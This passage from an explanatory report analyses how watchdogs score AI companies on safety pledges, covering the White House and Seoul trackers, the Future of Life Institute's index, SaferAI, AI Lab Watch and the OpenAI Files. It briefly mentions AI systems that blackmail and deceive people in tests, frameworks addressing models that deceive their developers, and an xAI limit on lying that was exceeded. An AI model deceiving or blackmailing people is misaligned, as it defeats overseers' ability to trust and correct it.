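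A point usually rests on the company's own description of what it does, so it doesn't prove good conduct either. A critic interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* complained that even when companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the companies had tested. The researchers also awarded points for helpful steps but didn't subtract any for harmful ones. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from detection.

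A point also does not show that the pledge changed anything. The search script looked for actions companies had taken since the beginning of 2023, at least six months before any of them signed. Salesforce got its point on child protection for its role in an industry task force, and the source for that role dates from 2019.

### How splitting and weighting change the score

Dividing a promise into indicators can hold a company to more than it promised. Signatories agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find flaws in AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The pledge required only one of these, but Wang and colleagues made each a separate indicator, so a company that did one scored 50%. Adobe, for instance, had extended its existing programme to its AI image generator, which appears to be exactly what it promised. Giving full marks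 to every company that did at least one would have raised the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%.

The researchers were stricter on some indicators than on others. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI, because an initiative had to cover all four. OpenAI and Microsoft had started a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers denied OpenAI the point because the fund was described as covering only capabilities. If they had been as strict about protecting children, they would have awarded far fewer points for it.

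Every indicator also counts equally. All 16 companies earned the point for describing what their models can do, which they would want to do anyway for marketing. That point counts as much as the one for having a programme to detect employees who might steal model weights. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outside reports have two, so the first commitment counts three and a half times as much as the second. This difference comes from the number of separate items the White House wrote into each promise, and there is no reason to think it reflects their importance.

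Giving each of the eight commitments equal weight instead lowers the overall average from 53% to 49%. Microsoft moves ahead of Google, and Cohere falls from 43% to 35%. But the same six companies stay at the top and Apple at the bottom, so the broad ranking is fairly solid. Small gaps mean very little, because the two scorers had initially disagreed on an average of seven points per company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft finished one point apart from each other.

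Scorers can also give criteria different weights. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management standards. Weighting keeps trivial items from counting as much as important ones, but SaferAI then has to defend each weight. Wang and colleagues released all their scores, so readers who dislike equal weights can recalculate the result.

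### Why the early signatories scored higher

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

These two findings amount to one, because all six Forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average, so there is no sign that signing early made a difference on its own.

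Membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company shared information about risks. The two indicators involved account for about 5 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. This is plausible because the pledges were written with frontier developers in mind. But large companies also have more resources to publish documents, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

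### The Seoul Tracker

The Seoul commitments avoid part of the disclosure problem, because their central promise was to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. Anyone could tell without inside information that a company had missed the deadline if it had published nothing by 10 February 2025.

The Midas Project (2025) released its Seoul Commitment Tracker that month, which gave each of the 16 original signatories a letter grade. The organisation checked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, and judged the quality of its policy as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. Ten companies had failed to fulfil at least one component. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

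METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed no published framework for six of the original signatories, which matches the number of Fs. The other four of the ten, including Meta and xAI, had published something incomplete, and xAI's framework was still a draft.

None of the six companies that had fulfilled every component earned a grade above B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, though it gave some credit to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. A summary can easily omit this part of the assessment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cited the tracker for the finding that six firms had "fully met the commitments", without making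 clear how low their grades were.

Two policies published just before the deadline show why the Midas Project wanted to grade quality. Meta promised to protect its models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Both policies would earn a point for publication, even though their wording leaves the companies a lot of room not to act.

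The grades are still one organisation's opinion. The tracker's creator asked readers not to take them too seriously, and planned to revise them as companies published or changed their policies. In a later version of its list, stored in December 2025, METR noted that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other four companies with the lowest grades had still published nothing of either kind. A grader might now raise Samsung's F if they thought a framework for on-device AI addressed the dangers that the Seoul commitments were about.

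### What the two methods reward

Companies score well in the White House study by publishing something relevant on as many of the 30 subjects as possible, and in the Seoul Tracker by publishing a single good document. Nine companies signed both pledges, and some of them did much better under one method than the other. IBM scored 53% in the White House study, ahead of Cohere's 43%, but Cohere had published a safety framework by the Seoul deadline and IBM had not. OpenAI came first in the White House study, one point ahead of Anthropic, while Anthropic came first in the tracker. These results don't contradict each other, since the pledges differ, but a company could truthfully advertise only its better result.

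The two methods also fail in different ways. A company could raise its White House score by publishing a short page on each missing subject, without changing how it builds or tests anything. Raising its grade on the tracker with filler would be harder, because the grader looks for vagueness. But a letter grade combines several judgements, and two fair-minded graders could easily disagree about whether a policy deserves a C or a D, while yes-or-no scoring shows a company exactly which points it lost. For a pledge to publish something, it is probably most useful to report compliance and quality separately, so that readers don't mistake a complete document for a good one.

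### Writing pledges that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate such pledges:

- **Be precise.** A pledge should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it.
- **Fit the promise to the company.** Governments should tailor commitments to individual companies or to their role in the supply chain, such as developing models or building products on them.
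- **Let the public verify the result.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that explains what they did for each commitment.

Precise wording would have prevented many of the 117 disagreements between the scorers, and tailored promises would have removed the need for default points. Tailoring would also help when companies rely on each other's models. In 2023, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge gave Microsoft 75% for its safety policies. They took off points mainly because its section on scaling up models responsibly referred to a policy that OpenAI was still writing. A pledge that specified what each company had to do would have made this section easier to judge.

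The recommendation on verification matters most, because only disclosure can show whether a company that scored zero failed to act or acted without saying so. Disclosure would also help show the pledge's influence, since Wang and colleagues want the reports to clarify whether companies acted differently because of it. But a company's own report isn't enough. Eight signatories had already published or discussed accounts of how they had met the White House commitments, and the researchers rejected some of their claims. Meta, for instance, said it had kept its promise to share information by releasing material to the public, but the researchers were looking for information shared beyond those public releases.

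The researchers preferred a web page on which Anthropic matches its actions to each of its commitments, though they noted that the page did not prove compliance. With such a page, a watchdog knows where to look, which would have saved the researchers a lot of searching.

Governments may worry that companies would refuse to sign anything so specific, but some have at least accepted tailored commitments. In a later pledge, the White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties that reflected the platforms they run.

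## How experts grade AI companies

Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index look beyond any single pledge and grade companies on matters ranging from safety tests to the treatment of whistleblowers. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) states that the index aims to create "reputational pressure" that offsets the commercial rewards for neglecting safety.

### From evidence to a grade

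The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The institute chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of model capability and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

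Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, outside test results and news reports. They also sent every company a survey. They then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): how a company tests for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the tests
- **Current harms** (9): results on public safety tests, serious incidents, privacy and military use
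- **Safety frameworks** (4): the quality of the company's written policy
- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- **Governance and accountability** (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
- **Information sharing** (10): what the company publishes, which pledges it has signed and how it lobbies

Seven unpaid reviewers graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. Each reviewer read the evidence for a domain and gave each company a single letter grade for it, rather than scoring the 37 indicators one by one. Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Not every reviewer graded every domain.

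The institute asked reviewers to apply an absolute standard instead of ranking the companies against each other, and described what each letter grade meant. For example, a safety framework deserves a B if it covers the main risks with defined thresholds and has only minor gaps, and a D if it is vague about risks and who is responsible for them.

To get a company's score, the institute turned the reviewers' letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged them within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Governance, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with ten. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't recalculate the result with different weights, although they can for the study of the White House commitments.

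| Company | Score | Grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
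| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

### Why Anthropic's grades don't average to its score

Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, but the institute published a score of 2.66.

The gap comes from rounding. The institute averages the exact domain scores and uses letters only for display, and it appears to round every score down to the next letter grade. For example, Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the institute gave it a C+.

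The other companies fit the same explanation. All nine scored higher than their letters imply, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai). If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some would probably have scored lower than their letters imply. The difference is largest near the bottom of the table because an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, so two companies with an F in the same domain may have received quite different scores from the reviewers.

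### Why OpenAI lost its C+

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026 because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the C+ boundary of 2.3. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI hardly changed, from 0.36 to 0.38, but the two companies had the same grade in December and were one step apart in July. The institute's staff also seem to have made a mistake at this boundary, since their results table gives OpenAI a C while the text beside it gives a C+ for the same 2.28.

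A fall of 0.03 means that OpenAI's six domain scores fell by a total of 0.18. If all seven reviewers had marked every domain, lowering about four of OpenAI's 42 marks by one step would have caused this fall. With fewer reviewers per domain, fewer changes would have been enough. The panel also changed between editions, so the fall is too small to show that OpenAI's conduct got worse.

The domain grades are more informative than the average. OpenAI's grade fell from B to C+ for risk assessment, and by one step each for governance and information sharing. It rose by one step each for current harms and existential safety. These changes largely cancelled out in the average.

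### Four weakened pause pledges

The finding that attracted the most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* led with it. The Future of Life Institute sets out the old and new positions from the companies' own documents:

| Company | Earlier position | Position in June 2026 |
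|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" threshold until safeguards are specified, but possibly relax requirements if a rival releases a risky system without similar safeguards |
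| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold, later softened to "may" | No commitment to a hold |
| Meta | "Stop" at the highest threshold and "Do not release" at the next | Develop or deploy "with mitigations" |

This is the best-supported finding in the index, because anyone can compare the documents. But the four changes are not equally serious. OpenAI still promises to halt at its highest threshold. It may relax its requirements only if it says so publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm and remains more protective than its rival. Google's framework still permits external release only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable, though it doesn't make clear which body.

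The changes also happened over a longer period than the headline suggests. OpenAI made its change in April 2025, and Google removed the last mention of a hold later that year. Only Anthropic and Meta weakened their pledges after the Winter 2025 edition.

Russell went further in a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026), the web page that accompanies the report. He said companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. None of the four policies states such a plan. Anthropic's comes closest, because it lets the company justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks with competitors'. If that comparison plays a major role, the company's board must approve.

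The two companies that had weakened their pledges since the previous edition still received higher grades for their safety frameworks. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. Both had also made improvements that reviewers liked. Anthropic now promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, and Meta describes in more detail how its models could contribute to a catastrophe.

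The institute's description of an A-grade framework mentions thresholds, safeguards and governance, but not a duty to stop. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but outsiders cannot tell how many points the company lost for it. A company could apparently raise its grade by replacing a firm promise with a longer and better organised document, which is a serious weakness in an index meant to hold companies to their promises.

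### How far the editions can be compared

The institute published editions in 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. In the first, seven reviewers graded six companies. Since then, the number of companies has grown and the panel and indicators have changed, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from a company's long-run trend.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because the Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added only two, on serious incidents and military use, both in the current harms domain. Adding Mistral shouldn't have affected the other companies' scores, since reviewers were not supposed to grade on a curve.

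| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |

The change of reviewers is a bigger problem. Two of the eight from December, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, were not on the July panel, and Trager joined it. This matters most for companies that publish very little, because reviewers disagree about how to grade missing information. When they graded the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there either. A company that publishes nothing could move from a D to an F just because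 a different reviewer graded it.

In risk assessment, Z.ai fell from D+ to F, and DeepSeek and Alibaba fell from D to F, although the six indicators stayed the same. The three companies may have disclosed less about their newer models, or the panel may have become less forgiving. The institute had also started asking more detailed questions about whether outside testers were independent, which could have lowered grades across the domain.

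Differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little. Meta's rise is better supported, because the company published a fuller framework in April 2026 and ran more internal and external tests. But its move from sixth place to fourth overstates the improvement, since only 0.07 points separated those places in December.

### Who answered the survey

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Five companies also answered in Winter 2025, when Meta was the only American company that refused, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025). The fifth respondent that winter was evidently Z.ai, because its 2026 answers refer to its earlier ones.

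Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now take part, compared with little or no interest at the start. However, the number taking part did not grow between the last two editions, even though the number of companies graded rose from eight to nine. Meta joined and xAI left.

In both editions the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI ranked fourth when it answered and seventh when it didn't, and Meta made nearly the opposite move. Companies that care more about safety may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it, so this doesn't prove that answering raises a score. Z.ai also held fifth place in 2026 by only 0.01. But answering is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, so a company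 that refuses probably loses some points.

Some answers were surprisingly frank. OpenAI admitted that outside testers finished their work only after many of its own staff were already using the model, which watchdogs could hardly have learned any other way. It also admitted having no written policy requiring it to tell any authority if a model exceeded the company's own limit on acceptable risk.

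Google said that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests, and that the model card did not mention them. It also said it considered the earlier Gemini 3 Pro its most recent "new" flagship under its safety framework. Google had relied on a similar interpretation when the Midas Project asked about Deep Think.

The published survey contains at least one clear mistake. Google's answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro also appears in OpenAI's column, where it makes no sense. The evidence on safety frameworks is also incomplete. It lists only xAI's August 2025 framework, although xAI had written another for SB 53 in December, and it omits the governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. These errors may not have changed any grades, but a panel that works from a prepared file relies on the people who prepare it to make it accurate and complete.

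The survey went out in April, before the grading, so respondents could not comment on the results. Mistral, which came last, later told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about one indicator, which covers whether a company prevents customers from training the safeguards out of a model. A developer can do little to prevent this once people have the weights. But the institute also counted open weights in Mistral's favour, as a form of access for outside researchers. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba also release open models, and all scored higher. Mistral could also have published the safety framework it promised in Seoul while still releasing open weights.

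### Reviewers who also campaign

Axios noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share this concern. On the day the index came out, Russell warned a UN conference about AI systems that blackmail and deceive people in tests.

Holding strong views about AI risk doesn't disqualify a reviewer. It would be hard to find an expert without an opinion, and people who worry less about the danger would have their own bias. A severe panel would lower every company's grade but should leave their order much the same. The possibility of bias therefore casts more doubt on the claim that the best company deserves only a C+ than on Anthropic's ranking above Meta.

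A reviewer with a stake in a particular dispute is more worrying. One indicator assesses companies' positions on AI laws, and Revanur's organisation lobbies for such laws and has criticised OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but Revanur's position is hard to reconcile with that description. She may have graded OpenAI fairly. Publishing the reviewers' marks without names, or at least the spread of marks in each domain, would let readers see whether one unusually harsh reviewer had affected the result.

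Another indicator records whether companies have endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. The institute has a stake in this indicator because, as Kulp reported, it recruited signatories for the statement. A company can have good reasons to reject such a ban, so declining to support the grader's campaign is poor evidence of irresponsibility. The indicator seems to have had little effect on grades. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign, and Z.ai's grade for information sharing still fell from C- to D.

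Reviewers also decide how much weight to give each issue, and they can do so inconsistently. They explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped earlier bans, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence contracts. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and treating every company consistently. It has chosen judgement, which lets reviewers consider important facts that don't fit a checklist but makes inconsistencies like this one harder to prevent.

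### Whether the index rewards disclosure or safety

Like the White House study, the index relies mostly on what companies publish. The institute accepts that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade companies on how well they protect their model weights, for example, because they disclose too little for a fair comparison.

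If the information sharing domain were left out, Anthropic's score would fall to about 2.5, OpenAI's to about 2.2 and Google DeepMind's to about 1.8. The nine companies would stay in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba would be too close to separate. So the ranking doesn't depend on giving points directly for openness.

This test doesn't settle the matter, because disclosure affects other domains too. Reviewers can't give credit for a dangerous-capability test they have never heard of. Grades for current harms depend least on what companies choose to reveal, since outsiders run many of the safety tests, and journalists and courts bring incidents to light. The same three companies lead in this domain, but Z.ai and Alibaba both get a C-, well ahead of Meta's D-. Reviewers criticised Meta over child safety, including a $375 million jury finding, and xAI over reports that its chatbot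 Grok had produced sexualised images of minors.

Meta's fourth place therefore owes much to its documents. Readers who care about planning for future dangers may think that reasonable, but current harms matter more to someone choosing a chatbot for a teenager. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly recommends that business customers use the index to compare how suppliers govern themselves, and warns that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

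Better information could also lower companies' grades. A company that reports a serious incident may lose points it would have kept by hiding it. The institute responds by adding sources that companies don't control, such as investigative journalism, and by giving credit for reporting incidents. These measures reduce the incentive to hide incidents but can't remove it entirely.

### A standard that nobody meets

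No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, and six got an F. The institute's own summary is slightly confusing on this point, because it says that no company "exceeds C-".

The standard for an A is extremely demanding. A company needs an evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards against losing control of its systems. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Russell asking for proof that the annual risk of losing control is no more than one in a hundred million, a requirement he compares to those for nuclear reactors. The institute found no public quantitative plan at any of the nine companies.

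Nobody currently knows how to calculate such a probability for an advanced AI system, so a critic could fairly call an A unattainable. The Future of Life Institute replies that the companies chose the goal, and that the quality of a company's plan should match the scale of what it is trying to build. Many of the companies say they expect to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities within a few years, and industry leaders accept that it could be catastrophic. The Institute's reply is a good one, because a company that can't show its system will be safe shouldn't get a better grade just because other companies can't either.

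The grades in this domain still have a problem, which is that a company can lead without an explicit strategy. The institute found that none of the three leaders had one, and that they scored above the others because of their research and their support for outside researchers. OpenAI disagrees. In its survey response, it said that it had a public plan for keeping advanced AI safe and controllable, and linked to it. The institute evidently read that plan as a set of principles and research topics.

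Some reviewers also marked companies down for relying on methods they considered mistaken. One objected to using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another thought alignment, training a model to pursue the intended goals, was also inadequate as a main strategy. Many researchers would disagree with both reviewers. A low grade may therefore mean that a company has no plan or that the reviewer doesn't believe in the plan it has.

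The domain lowers the scores but hardly affects the ranking, and the first four companies would keep their places without it. Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9, a B-, which is still not a strong endorsement, and OpenAI's would rise to about 2.4, returning it to a C+. The headline that no company beat a C+ therefore depends on including this domain.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI's assessment is much narrower. It uses 65 weighted criteria to grade only how well a company's published framework would manage risk, not chatbot incidents, lobbying or research output. A company with an excellent policy could therefore score well even if it ignored that policy.

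SaferAI divides risk management into four parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The most distinctive idea is in the analysis, where a company should first decide how much risk it will accept. It should then choose a measurable sign that the risk is getting too high, and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet when that sign appears. For example, a company could set the rule that if a model scores above X on a certain test, its defences must block at least Y% of attacks.

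By this standard, a numerical limit has little value on its own. xAI's August 2025 framework set definite limits, including one on lying that AI Lab Watch caught the company exceeding. But the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied its limits to particular safeguards or explained who would decide what to do if a model crossed one, so the limit that helped reveal a breach was still a weak way to manage risk.

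AI Lab Watch focuses on what companies do to prevent catastrophes. Because Stein-Perlman works alone, his scorecard should be more consistent than one from a panel whose members weigh things differently, but there are no other graders to correct his errors. He last updated it in September 2025, before Anthropic and Meta rewrote their policies, so it is now a poor guide to either company.

Agreement between these ratings and the index would also be weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute borrows from both raters. It uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence to grade safety frameworks, though its own reviewers decide the marks. For existential safety, it uses Stein-Perlman's list of companies' safety research, which institute staff extended to cover more companies and research up to May 2026. If SaferAI had misread a framework or Stein-Perlman had missed a group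 of papers, the institute could easily repeat the error.

The companies' ranking can change with the question being asked, even when the evidence is shared. On the extended research list, Anthropic has 46 publications since 2023, Google DeepMind has 40 and OpenAI has 28. Meta has 9, Alibaba has 4 and the other four companies have none. Google DeepMind is well ahead of OpenAI on this count, but the institute's panel gave OpenAI a higher grade for existential safety and a higher overall score. In the White House study, OpenAI finished narrowly ahead of Anthropic. The evidence that these three companies do better than the rest is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular order among them.

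## How watchdogs investigate governance, money and political influence

Tracking and grading rely mostly on what AI companies publish about safety. Companies publish much less about who controls them, who gains from their decisions and who pays for political campaigns that serve their interests. To find out, watchdogs have to use records made for other purposes, such as lawsuits, tax returns and old web pages, and talk to former employees who are willing.

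Investigators usually begin with a timeline of promises, payments, appointments and policy changes. They need to check anything odd against a second source, preferably of a different kind, and then ask the people concerned for comment. The finished account cites a source for each claim, but its weakest points tend to be the connections between claims. One record may prove that A hired B, and another that B works with C, but neither proves that A asked C for anything.

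### What each kind of source can prove

| Source | What it can establish | What usually stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate filings | When a company began and what its charter requires | Who owns it, if it is a private Delaware company |
| Court records | What people alleged or swore to, and any internal documents they produced | Whether an allegation is true, until a court rules on it |
| Nonprofits' tax returns | Income, senior staff's pay and the largest contractors | Who the donors were, and anything from the past year |
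| Election records | Who gave money to a political committee and whom it paid | Why the donor gave, and what the recipient did with the money |
| Archived web pages | What an organisation told the public on a given date | Why it later changed the page |
| Advertising archives | Who placed an advert, its rough cost and its audience | Whether it persuaded anyone |
| Leaked documents and messages | What somebody wrote at the time | Whether the writer was right, and what the leaker left out |
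| Former employees | How people inside the company reached a decision | Whether they remember it fairly |

Election records are unusually good evidence because US law requires super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, to name their donors. But these names aren't always informative. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the pro-industry super PAC network, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A campaign-finance watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. The funding of nonprofits that campaign on political issues is even harder to trace, since they don't have to disclose their donors.

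Advertising archives can fill some of the gaps. Build American AI, the nonprofit sister group of Leading the Future, boasted of signing up more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data from Google and Meta to calculate that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts asking people to sign up, or slightly more than a dollar per supporter. The supporters may sincerely agree with the group, but they were prompted to join. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in the same kind of archive. One advert praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Few voters would have seen both, so the contradiction was hard to notice until someone collected the adverts.

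Investigators also look for patterns in what people publish. In January 2026, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project noticed suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) argued that the posts hinted at a coordinated effort, and he asked in the subtitle whether somebody was paying for them. He was right to leave this as a question, because similar wording suggests a shared script, but people also copy each other without being paid. Only a contract, a record of payment or a confession could prove that money changed hands.

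### What insiders may tell

Former employees can explain what the documents mean, but many have signed agreements that limit what they may say. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal the company's private information, while non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company, even over things that are already public. If a non-disparagement agreement also forbids them to disclose the agreement itself, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee who says nothing critical has no complaints or has agreed not to voice them.

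OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements became notorious because they threatened staff with the loss of shares they had already earned. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes "restrictive NDA agreements and threats to vested equity". For an early employee of a fast-growing company, those shares can be worth far more than years of salary. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the non-disparagement terms.

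Former employees still had to keep the company's secrets, which limits the evidence they can give. They may be free to say that safety came second, but not to describe the test result that led them to think so. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". His seniority makes the claim worth taking seriously, but a watchdog has no evidence to check it against.

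SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but it gives them no similar protection for taking the same information to a watchdog.

### The OpenAI Files

The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published the OpenAI Files on 18 June 2025. They drew on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, and arranged the material in four areas:

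- **Restructuring:** OpenAI's plan to change its legal form, and what the public might lose by it
- **The chief executive's integrity:** complaints from colleagues about Sam Altman's honesty and conduct
- **Transparency and safety:** broken safety promises, rushed product launches and attempts to silence critics
- **Conflicts of interest:** directors who might gain personally from the restructuring they were overseeing

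OpenAI's restructuring was the most urgent subject because it had not yet happened. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to ensure advanced AI would benefit all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm and capped investors' returns. According to the Tech Oversight Project, the restructuring could remove the legal duty to put the public before investors, abolish the caps and transfer control from the nonprofit's board to a for-profit company.

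The first two of these claims rest on firm ground, since readers can compare OpenAI's founding documents with its later plans. The third was partly out of date. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that OpenAI had dropped its plan to spin off the for-profit arm in May. Under the new plan, the nonprofit would control a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The watchdogs could reply that those directors would still owe duties to shareholders, and that control on paper may not amount to much. But that is a different argument from saying that the nonprofit would lose control. (OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, with the nonprofit still formally in charge.)

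The evidence about Altman is mostly testimony. The board dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Nolan recounts what several senior colleagues reportedly thought of him. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told staff she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", meaning AI that matches human abilities. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, said he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button". Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left in 2020, described his tactics as "gaslighting".

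The agreement among so many people who worked closely with Altman is striking, but their accounts are less independent than they appear because the journalist Karen Hao reported all of them, in a magazine article and a book. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic, Leike joined it, and Murati and Sutskever have started their own AI companies. They may have left because they sincerely held these criticisms, but they now benefit if customers and recruits distrust OpenAI.

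The watchdogs were suitably careful in writing of directors with "significant potential conflicts of interest". Records can show that a director owns part of a business that stands to gain from OpenAI's growth, but they rarely show that this changed the director's vote. A good conflict-of-interest rule requires the director to stay out of the decision even without such proof.

Nolan found that media outlets had already reported much of this information over the years, and Johnston called the work "an archival project" in an interview with The Verge for *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025). Compiling it was still useful. A complaint from 2020 and another from 2024 may each look like a personal quarrel, but readers are more likely to see a pattern when both are on one page. However, a long list of sources can make a case look stronger than it is,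 especially if several of them repeat the same original account.

Johnston also told The Verge that the compilers were asking readers to draw their own conclusions. But in the press release, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, had already said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and engaged in self-dealing. Her claims go much further than the collection's description of itself as a set of "documented concerns", since a document can prove that a board member felt deceived without proving that Altman lied.

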